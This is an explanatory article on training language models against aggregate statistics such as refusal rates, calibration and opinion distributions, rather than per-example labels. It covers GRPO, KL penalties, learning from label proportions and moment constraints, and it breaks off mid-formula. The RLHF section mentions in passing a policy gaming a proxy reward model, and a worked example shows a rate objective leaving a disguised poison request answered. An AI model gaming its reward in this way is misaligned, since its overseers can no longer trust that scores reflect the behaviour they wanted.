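# Training AI models on aggregate properties instead of per-example targets

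## What per-example and aggregate objectives tell a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It responds to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict a very large amount of existing text, then adjust its behavior in further rounds of training called post-training. Each round needs an objective, which is a number computed from the model's outputs that the training procedure raises or lowers by changing the model's parameters.

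Developers usually build a training objective from per-example targets, each of which is a correct answer, label or score attached to one prompt or response. An aggregate objective instead depends on a statistic of many outputs, such as a rate, an average or a whole distribution. Several goals in AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, are about such statistics. A developer may want a model to decline roughly the right share of requests, to be right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence (calibration), or to treat groups of people alike. Developers can constrain the statistic directly, or decide what each response should have been and train on that. A statistic constrains individual responses far less than a list of answers does. This can leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact, but it can also let the model reach the target statistic in ways the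 developer didn't intend.

### The machinery of post-training

Post-training borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where the thing being trained is called a policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The same prompt can produce different responses, and training changes the probability of each.

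The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies a good response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training raises its probability by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Every token of the demonstration is a target here, including choices of wording that nobody cares about.

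Some qualities are hard to write down as demonstrations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew up around them, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts. OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and from the rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network whose output $r(x,y)$ estimates how much a person would like response $y$. In the last step the policy answered 31,000 prompts itself, and training made its high-scoring responses more probable. Training on responses that the current model itself produces is called on-policy training. The objective is

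$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people like, and a policy that chases it too far will find responses that score well and read badly. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before the training in question. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

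$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models' response distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If the reference model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and the trained model refuses it 30% of the time, with nothing else about the responses changed, the divergence on that prompt is $0.3\ln 3 + 0.7\ln(7/9)$, or about 0.15. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes such a change.

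Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older RLHF systems train an extra network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward a response ought to get, so that the actual reward can be compared with something. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it samples a rollout group of $G$ responses, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

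$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This number, the advantage, applies to every token of response $i$. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The full objective also clips the size of each update and subtracts a KL penalty towards the reference model. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three each get about −0.58. Groups are larger in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16.

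Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any part of the reward that all responses in the group share. Rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 10 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If every response earns the same reward, the numerators are all zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty to that step. The standard deviation is then zero too, so *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under the denominator.

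### Two losses and their gradients

Take $N$ prompts and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model refuses prompt $i$. If someone has labelled each prompt, with $y_i = 1$ for "refuse" and $y_i = 0$ for "answer", the standard per-example loss is

$$L_{\text{ex}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

If all anyone has specified is a target rate $\tau$, an aggregate loss will do:

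$$L_{\text{agg}} = (r - \tau)^2, \qquad r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

The squared difference is one of several options. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) compares the same per-example loss with a loss on counts, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct total.

Training follows the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and steps the opposite way. The two gradients are easiest to compare in terms of the log-odds of refusal, $s_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$:

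$$\nabla L_{\text{ex}} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla s_i, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{agg}} = 2(r-\tau)\,\nabla r = \frac{2(r-\tau)}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla s_i.$$

In the first expression, each prompt has its own signed number, $p_i - y_i$, so the loss can push towards refusal on one prompt and away from it on another. The second expression multiplies the gradient of the rate by a single signed number, $r - \tau$, so the loss pushes every prompt towards refusal when the rate is below the target and away from refusal when it is above.

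When the model's overall refusal rate matches the target, the gradient of the aggregate loss is zero, regardless of which prompts the model refuses. The per-example loss keeps pushing the probability of a correct refusal towards 1, even when it is 0.97.

In practice nobody can compute $p_i$ for a language model by adding up the probabilities of all possible refusals, so training uses samples. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues at Meta, 2026) derives the sampled version for any number of categories, with the loss $\frac12\sum_z(\text{frequency}_z - \text{target}_z)^2$. For the two categories "refused" and "answered", this equals $(r-\tau)^2$. The paper proves that the right reward for a response is the target frequency of its category minus the actual frequency. If the target refusal rate is 30% and the actual rate is 20%, each refusal gets a reward of +0.1 and each answer gets −0.1,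 regardless of the prompt.

The actual frequency can be estimated by counting within the rollout group of a single prompt or by pooling the counts over a batch of prompts. If the goal is for a model to refuse 30% of requests overall, only the pooled count expresses it. Counting per prompt requires the model to refuse *each* request 30% of the time, even a request for a cake recipe.

GRPO somewhat distorts the pooled version. If all sixteen responses to a prompt are refusals, they share one reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. When the gap is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap's size and leaves only its sign in the advantage. A model at 29% then gets updates about as large as a model at 5%, until the gap is small enough for the floor in the denominator to matter. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge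 that GRPO's normalisation and clipping make the update differ from the exact gradient. The gradient of the loss therefore shrinks as the rate nears the target, but the updates in a given implementation may follow this pattern only approximately or not at all.

### Three refusals out of ten

Suppose a model must refuse 3 of 10 prompts. Labeling each prompt narrows the $2^{10} = 1024$ possible patterns of refusals to one, which supplies ten bits of information. A target refusal rate of 30% narrows them only to $\binom{10}{3} = 120$, which supplies about three bits.

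Of those 120 patterns, one is right. Another 21 swap one harmful prompt for a harmless one and so contain two mistakes, 63 contain four, and 35 contain six because they refuse three harmless prompts and answer all three harmful ones. All 120 have a loss of zero. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, prove more generally that where the rarer label makes up a fraction $\eta$ of a group, a classifier can match the proportion and still get a fraction $2\eta$ of the group wrong. That is six mistakes in ten when three of the ten prompts are harmful, and every case when the split is even.

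Training's choice among the 120 depends in large part on the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the gradient. This factor is largest when $p_i$ is one half and close to zero when the model is nearly certain either way, so the rate loss mostly changes refusal probabilities on prompts where the model is already uncertain. In the invented example below, prompts A, B and C should be refused. C is a request for a poison, presented as chemistry homework. D is harmless, but it asks how to "kill" a process on a computer. The model starts with an overall refusal rate of 20%.

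| Prompt | Refusal wanted | Refusal probability at the start | Push from the labels, $y_i - p_i$ | Push from the rate, in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$ | Refusal probability once the rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, openly harmful | yes | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.97 |
| B, harmful | yes | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.25 | 0.92 |
| C, harmful, disguised | yes | 0.02 | +0.98 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| D, harmless, alarming | no | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.24 | 0.91 |
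| six ordinary questions | no | 0.02 each | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0.03 each |

The last column shows the result of following the gradient of the rate loss until the rate reaches 30%, with each prompt's log-odds changing independently. The model ends up refusing A, B and D, but it answers the poison request almost as readily as before. Because the rate now matches the target exactly, the loss has zero gradient. Labels would have produced the largest gradient on C from the start.

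This freedom is also what makes the method attractive. Nobody had to write a label for D, which helps if labelers disagree about prompts like it or get them wrong, because a wrong label forces a wrong answer and a target rate does not. The model's answers to the six ordinary questions barely changed. A developer can also use the freedom to choose, among all the distributions that meet the target, the one closest in KL divergence to the original model, as *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) does. When the statistic is an average of scores, though, the freedom also lets very good cases offset bad ones.

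### Behaviours that move together

The table simplifies by treating the ten log-odds as if they could move separately. In a neural network they all depend on the same parameters $\theta$, so a step that raises the probability of refusing D will also shift the model's behaviour on prompts that resemble D. A coupled behaviour is one that shifts when training targets another behaviour, because the two share parameters or occur together in outputs. Collateral damage is an unwanted shift in a coupled behaviour.

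*DeepSeek-R1* shows that training a model on one property can change another. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to solve reasoning problems using GRPO and two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model also began mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read, even though neither reward depended on language. For the next model, R1, the team added a third reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language, and found that it slightly lowered performance.

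Kulkarni and colleagues saw a related drift under more controlled conditions. They started from a model fine-tuned to write its solutions about equally often in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French, then trained it on correctness alone. The model drifted mostly into Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and into Spanish on the other.

All of these rewards were per-example scores, so per-example objectives can cause collateral damage too. Training can change any behaviour that the objective doesn't constrain. An aggregate objective constrains fewer behaviours, which suggests more damage, but its gradient also stops once the statistic is right, which suggests less. Which effect is larger depends on how much the rate has to change and which other behaviours change with it, so the question needs experiments.

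### Rates in place of labels

Training on rates is older than today's language models. Early work used rates because labels are expensive, and people often know proportions even when labeling each case would cost too much.

Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, supplied the expected share of each label. Someone building a program to tag parts of speech knows, for instance, that nouns are common and conjunctions much rarer. Their method takes a handful of labelled examples and a large unlabelled set, and adds to the usual loss a penalty

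$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\tilde g \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} p_\theta(y \mid x)\Big),$$

where $\tilde g$ is the expected distribution of labels and $U$ is the unlabelled set. The penalty applies to the average prediction and leaves each single prediction free. On a protein-structure task with two labelled examples, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1%. With a hundred labelled examples the gain was under two points, and with a thousand it had disappeared, which is what one would expect of a rate that stands in for missing labels.

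Mann and McCallum also found that the model occasionally reached a degenerate solution, in which it assigned the same distribution to every example. If the three classes should make up 50%, 35% and 15% of the data, it predicted those probabilities for each item, which matches the target average but doesn't distinguish between items. In the refusal example, this would be a model that refuses each of the ten prompts with probability 0.3. To avoid this, they sharpened the predictions before averaging them, so that an uncertain prediction counted almost entirely towards its most likely class.

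Posterior regularization, from Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, replaced labels with bounds on expected quantities. Their running example is again part-of-speech tagging, with the knowledge that a sentence should contain at least one verb. The requirement holds in expectation, so the model may still give some probability to a verbless reading. Write $Q$ for the set of all distributions over labelings that respect the bounds. Training then maximises

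$$L(\theta) - \min_{q \in Q} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(Y)\,\|\,p_\theta(Y \mid X)\big),$$

the ordinary fit to the data ($L$ is a log-likelihood here, so larger is better) minus the distance from the model's predictions to the nearest member of $Q$. If $Q$ shrinks to one distribution, Ganchev and colleagues point out, the method becomes ordinary training on labels. That makes labels and rates two ends of one scale, with the size of the permitted set as the measure. Intermediate points exist as well: *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) describes such constraints as substitutes for labels that a designer can state for each instance or for the whole data set.

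Learning from label proportions goes furthest, because it can work without individual labels. The training data come in groups, called bags, and the learner gets only the proportion of each label in each bag. Election results have this form, since they give vote shares by district but not individual votes. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the set of all labelings that agree with a bag's proportions. For the ten prompts, this set is the 120 patterns. They show that the usual method, matching the average prediction to the known proportion, uses only part of the information in that proportion. The learner can also match the share of ordered *pairs* in which both members have a given label. Three refusals in ten give $3 \times 2 = 6$ such pairs out of 90, or 0.067, while the degenerate model that refuses each prompt with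 probability 0.3 gives $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Matching pairs therefore rules that model out, but it cannot distinguish between the 120 firm patterns, because they all give 0.067.

With many bags, a single classifier has to match all the proportions at once. If some bags are mostly refusals and others mostly answers, few classifiers can do this without getting the individual cases right. Yu and colleagues show that the error on individual labels stays small when nearly all the examples in each bag share a label, and that the number of bags sufficient to learn the proportions grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. If every bag is split evenly, the individual labels generally can't be recovered.

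In this literature, each example had a correct label, and researchers judged a method by how many of those labels it recovered. Recovering them requires variation between bags, but a developer who trains one refusal rate over one pool of prompts has only one bag.

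## Deciding whether a goal concerns single answers or the whole output

Some goals for a language model don't give each example a single correct label. If someone asks a model to flip a fair coin, neither "heads" nor "tails" is a mistake. Before writing an objective, a developer has to work out whether the goal concerns each answer or the answers as a whole.

### Three kinds of goal

Some goals can be met only across many responses, such as fair coin flips, a spread of opinions that matches a country's, or an even mix of languages. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that every outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw, so a reward has no correct answer to check. Only the frequency of each outcome matters. They told a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and it gave heads a probability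 of 0.678. Nobody could have spotted the error from one response, because such a coin does sometimes land heads.

A reader can usually judge whether a reply is harmful without seeing any others. Developers still track harmful replies as a rate, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a model, but the rate only counts individual failures. The ideal rate is zero, which determines the label for every reply because none can be harmful. Any higher target allows some harmful replies without specifying which ones.

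Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, but a per-example score can train it. If a model gives a wrong answer with 80% confidence, that doesn't show that 80% was the wrong number. To judge that, a developer has to check how often all the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But the developer can train calibration by scoring each stated probability against its outcome with a proper scoring rule, which on average gives the best score to the true probability. So knowing that a goal is statistical isn't enough to choose between a per-example objective and an aggregate one.

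### A test by reassignment

A goal concerns the whole output if it doesn't matter which answers have the property, as long as the total stays the same. If it does matter, the goal concerns individual answers, or at least smaller groups of answers than the total covers.

If a model simulates a thousand flips of a fair coin, swapping a head on flip 12 with a tail on flip 700 makes the output no worse, as long as such swaps don't create a pattern. A label for any single flip would be arbitrary, and labelling one flip "heads" would push the model towards heads on a prompt where it should have no preference.

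If a model gives a harmful reply to a request for nerve agent instructions instead of a request for a rude limerick, its rate of harmful replies is the same, but the result is far worse. The same is true of refusals. The invented model that answered the poison request refused at exactly the right rate. In these cases, someone has to judge the individual replies, whatever figure the developer publishes.

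Calibration falls between the two, because it concerns the group of answers given at each confidence level. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. It is well calibrated, and it doesn't matter which 80 of the first hundred are right. If it instead got 60 right in the first group and 80 in the second, it would still have 140 of 200 right and an average confidence of 70%, but it would be overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so accuracy has to be measured separately at each confidence level.

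### Which answers to count together

A developer can measure a rate over the answers to one prompt, the answers for one subgroup of people or topics, or all of a model's traffic. Suppose half of users write "flip a coin" and half write "toss a coin", and the model always answers "heads" to one wording and "tails" to the other. Over all traffic it produces 50% heads, the correct rate. But on each prompt it is off by 50 percentage points, and a user who repeats the request always gets the same result. Training on the pooled rate would not correct this. Measuring the rate per prompt would catch the problem, but would be wrong for an overall refusal rate. The reassignment test suggests measuring over the largest group within which answers can be swapped without harm.

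The same thing can happen with groups of people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine a yes-or-no question and two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model asked to answer for each group gets them the wrong way round. They measure the error with total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

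which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the population as a whole it is zero, because the model and the people both split evenly. Within each group it is 0.6.

Counting over smaller groups can help, but it makes the target noisier because each group has fewer respondents. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may produce differences between groups that actually agree.

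### Opinion surveys as targets

Opinion surveys are useful for testing this because they supply a target distribution for every question. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked a panel of Americans. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. They compared these probabilities with the human answers using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to make the two distributions match. If people answer "a great deal", a model that answers "not at all" therefore does worse than one that answers "a fair amount".

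All 60 demographic groups in the data matched the US population as a whole more closely than any of the models did. Training on human feedback tended to make the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, often the most popular one among liberals and moderates. Plenty of Americans would give each of those answers, but the model rarely gave the answers that other Americans would choose.

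Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys. They tested one model, from Anthropic, and by default its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Prompting the model to answer like a Russian brought its answers closer to Russia's overall, but it could overshoot. Its probability of calling sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while only about 31% of Russians said so. *Reflections and New Directions for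 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists both datasets as widely used benchmarks.

These results depend a good deal on how one gets a distribution from a model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three methods: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, having the model write out 30 sampled answers in a row, and having it state the percentages. They used 100 questions from each of the two earlier datasets, plus a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to answer for a named group, such as Democrats. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

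| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 written samples | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

The letter probabilities scored worse than giving every option the same probability, which scores 0.363. The stated percentages were the best of the three for every model. But on the questions with both kinds of estimate, they were only a little better than human annotators' guesses (0.204 for GPT-4 against 0.250 for the annotators), and people are known to be poor at guessing what the other party thinks.

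The gap between the columns matters for the choice of objective because a stated distribution is a single answer. "40% of Democrats would choose A" is right or wrong by itself, and a developer can train a model to give that answer with an ordinary per-example target. A researcher who wants simulated survey respondents can ask the model for percentages and then draw from them with a random number generator, as Meister and colleagues suggest, so the model never has to learn to sample.

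This works only if somebody supplies the generator. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three models to answer World Values Survey questions for particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to give when answering. A good score for the percentages is therefore weak evidence about the answers a user would get.

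Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tried correcting the distributions after the fact, without changing the models' weights. Using 15 models and three surveys, they fitted a regression to predict the share of people who chose each option from the share a model gave it. On held-out questions the correction improved the match in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average, and one to ten example distributions were often enough to fit it. But not every group benefited. With the models' stated percentages, the score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1 out of 100, while the score for Northern Europe fell from 86.2 to 84.1. Few of the differences for single groups were statistically significant, since each was based on about five questions.

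The gain may also reflect little knowledge of opinions. In the main World Values Survey results without demographic prompts, the corrected score is exactly 80.3 for nine of the 15 combinations of model and method, although the scores before correction ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. Most likely, the regression had learned to return nearly the same flat distribution whatever the model answered. Flat guesses can score well on surveys. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions in how well its answers matched one model's stated percentages. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolia ranked high because its answers happen to be spread nearly evenly over the options.

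The total variation distance between a model's answers and people's answers can also be small when the model leaves out a minority's answer. For example, if people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but as Wu and Bodhwani note, the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did change the weights, fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on OpinionQA with the distribution of human answers to each question as the target. The average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The loss is a sum over questions, so errors on different questions can't cancel out, which makes it a much tighter objective than a single rate over all the questions. Even so, a version that Jo trained on answers from the game show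 *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

### Whether a model should match a population

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to fairly reflect disagreement, and matching a population is only one of them. Overton pluralism means setting out all the reasonable answers to a question. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

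Of these, only distributional pluralism cannot be achieved in a single response. One response can lay out the main views on, say, closing streets to cars, and a grader can mark it down for leaving out a common view or including one that nobody holds. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to cover several views in this way.

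The case for distributional pluralism is clearest when the model stands in for people, for instance to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that AI systems in general ought to reflect human diversity, and that RLHF treats disagreement as noise around an average preference. They found that alignment training nearly always moved models' answers further from people's. For Gemma 7B, the distance from US survey answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.36 to 0.52. They suggest that this happens because pretraining rewards a model for producing each answer about as often as people write it, and alignment training does not.

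The main objection to matching a population's answers is that the model also copies the population's errors and prejudices. If a fifth of people believe something false about vaccines, a model that matches them will assert it in a fifth of its answers. Santurkar and colleagues raised this worry about their own dataset. They offered it as a way to probe models' behaviour and warned developers against optimising for it blindly. Sorensen and colleagues accept the point and suggest ruling out unreasonable answers first. But then somebody has to decide which answers are unreasonable, and the target is no longer the population's own distribution. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general assistant should match, and note that randomness is unwelcome in settings like customer support.

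Considering who sees the outputs resolves much of this dispute. A researcher simulating an electorate looks at thousands of answers and needs them to include voters' prejudices, because leaving those out would make the forecast wrong. Someone who asks an assistant a question sees only one answer. If that answer is a random draw from public opinion, the user gains little from other people getting different answers. Overton pluralism therefore looks like the better goal for an assistant, and it needs no aggregate objective.

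### Two measures of political even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of political bias, and neither measure requires a model to hold opinions in the same proportions as voters. Both companies want their models to avoid volunteering political views, but they differ on what to grade.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) grades pairs of responses. Its 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics, and each pair makes similar requests from opposite sides, such as arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Another model judges whether the two responses show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Two other scores cover refusals and whether responses acknowledge opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

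OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each response individually. It uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five slants each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without good reason. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Comparing the average scores for each slant also showed that strongly charged liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones.

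The two measures can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model writes a good essay for one party and a slightly weaker one for the other. Each essay may look fine to a grader who sees it alone, and the slant appears only when the two are compared. Suppose instead that the model encourages the anger of users from both parties equally. Its paired responses match, so it could do well on Anthropic's even-handedness score, but OpenAI's grader would penalise every response.

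Even when the unit to be graded is settled, graders don't always agree on what counts as even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, while human raters agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

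It also matters which responses a figure is averaged over. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, a model could slant nearly one in ten of those and still stay below 0.01%. Anthropic's figure is an average that weights all topics equally, so readers can't tell from a score of 95% whether the uneven pairs concern minor issues or abortion.

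Anthropic trains for even-handedness by rewarding individual responses that better match a written list of traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Even-handedness, like calibration, is therefore a property of several answers that a developer can train one answer at a time. But a reward computed from one essay doesn't reflect whether the opposite request got a weaker essay, so Anthropic still needs to compare answers to paired requests to find out whether the training worked.

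## Setting a target rate with the smallest change to the model

Some goals concern a model's output as a whole, such as the share of women among the people it writes about. Many different models would meet such a target, and some of them would write nonsense. Khalifa and colleagues choose, among the distributions that meet the target, the one closest in KL divergence to the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, so a developer can calculate in advance what else would change if training worked perfectly.

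### The closest distribution with the right averages

Take a single prompt for now, and write $a(x)$ for the probability that the reference model produces response $x$. A feature $\phi(x)$ is any number that a program can compute from the response, for instance 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 if it doesn't. The developer states the average $\mu$ that the feature should have. Statisticians call such averages moments, so this requirement is a moment constraint. The problem is then

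$$\min_p D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x p(x)\phi(x) = \mu, \quad \sum_x p(x) = 1.$$

The standard way to minimise under constraints is to add each one to the objective with a multiplier, here $\lambda$ and $\nu$, and set the derivative with respect to every $p(x)$ to zero:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{a(x)} + 1 - \lambda\phi(x) - \nu = 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)},$$

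where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\lambda$ is whatever number produces the right average. With several features, the exponent becomes $\sum_i \lambda_i\phi_i(x)$.

No other distribution does better. Let $c$ be any distribution that meets the constraint. Since $\log(p(x)/a(x))$ equals $\lambda\phi(x) - \log Z$, and $\phi$ has the same average under $c$ as under $p$, it follows that

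$$D_{\text{KL}}(c\,\|\,a) = D_{\text{KL}}(c\,\|\,p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,a).$$

The first term on the right is positive unless $c$ and $p$ are the same, so every alternative is further from the reference model.

For a yes/no feature the solution is very simple. It multiplies the probability of every response that has the feature by $e^\lambda$, then rescales everything. If the reference model has the feature at rate $\mu_0$, the odds change by the same factor:

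$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = e^{\lambda}\,\frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}.$$

Moving a rate from 10% to 50% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1, so $e^\lambda = 9$ and $\lambda = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. The KL divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A developer could get these outputs without training by sampling from the reference model, keeping every response with the feature and keeping each of the others with probability 1/9. This would keep a fifth of the samples, half of them with the feature.

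Khalifa and colleagues call a constraint pointwise if every response must have the feature, and distributional if the target rate lies between 0 and 1. For a pointwise constraint, $\lambda$ would have to be infinite, and the solution is the reference model with responses that lack the feature removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\ln\mu_0$, which is large for rare features. GPT-2 produced texts containing a word from a list of science terms 6% of the time, which gives a divergence of 2.8 nats. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) measured 2.79 in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

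A pointwise constraint amounts to a per-example target, because a single response can violate it, while a distributional constraint is an aggregate objective. A problem can include both, such as requiring every biography to be about a scientist and half of the biographies to be about women.

### What else changes

Because the factor $e^\lambda$ is the same for every response with the feature, those responses keep their relative probabilities, and so do the responses without it. If one biography of a woman was three times as likely as another, it still is. The solution only changes how often the model draws from each class:

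$$p(x) = \mu\, a(x \mid \phi=1) + (1-\mu)\, a(x \mid \phi=0).$$

Now let $g(x)$ be any other behaviour that someone cares about, such as the length of a response or whether it contains an insult. Averaging $g$ under $p$ and under $a$ and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[g] - \mathbb{E}_a[g] = (\mu-\mu_0)\big(\mathbb{E}_a[g \mid \phi=1] - \mathbb{E}_a[g \mid \phi=0]\big).$$

The side effect on another trait's rate is the change in the feature's rate times the difference between the trait's rates in responses with and without the feature. Suppose a developer raises a feature from 10% to 50% of responses, and a trait appears in 30% of responses with the feature and 20% of those without it. The trait's overall rate rises from $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 21\%$ to 25%. If a trait is equally common in both groups, its overall rate doesn't change.

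This also limits the possible damage. Moving one rate by 40 percentage points can't move the rate of any other yes/no behaviour by more than 40 points. For rare behaviours, the relative change matters more. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous and all the dangerous ones have the feature, raising the feature from 10% to 50% makes dangerous responses five times as common, even though their rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points.

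Every quantity in the formula comes from the reference model, so a developer can estimate side effects before training by sampling responses, checking each for $\phi$ and $g$, and comparing the two class averages. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general version for any reward $r$, which need not be a yes/no feature. If training ideally multiplies each probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales, the change in any other score $g$ is

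$$\text{Cov}_a\!\left(g,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_a[e^{r/\beta}]}\right),$$

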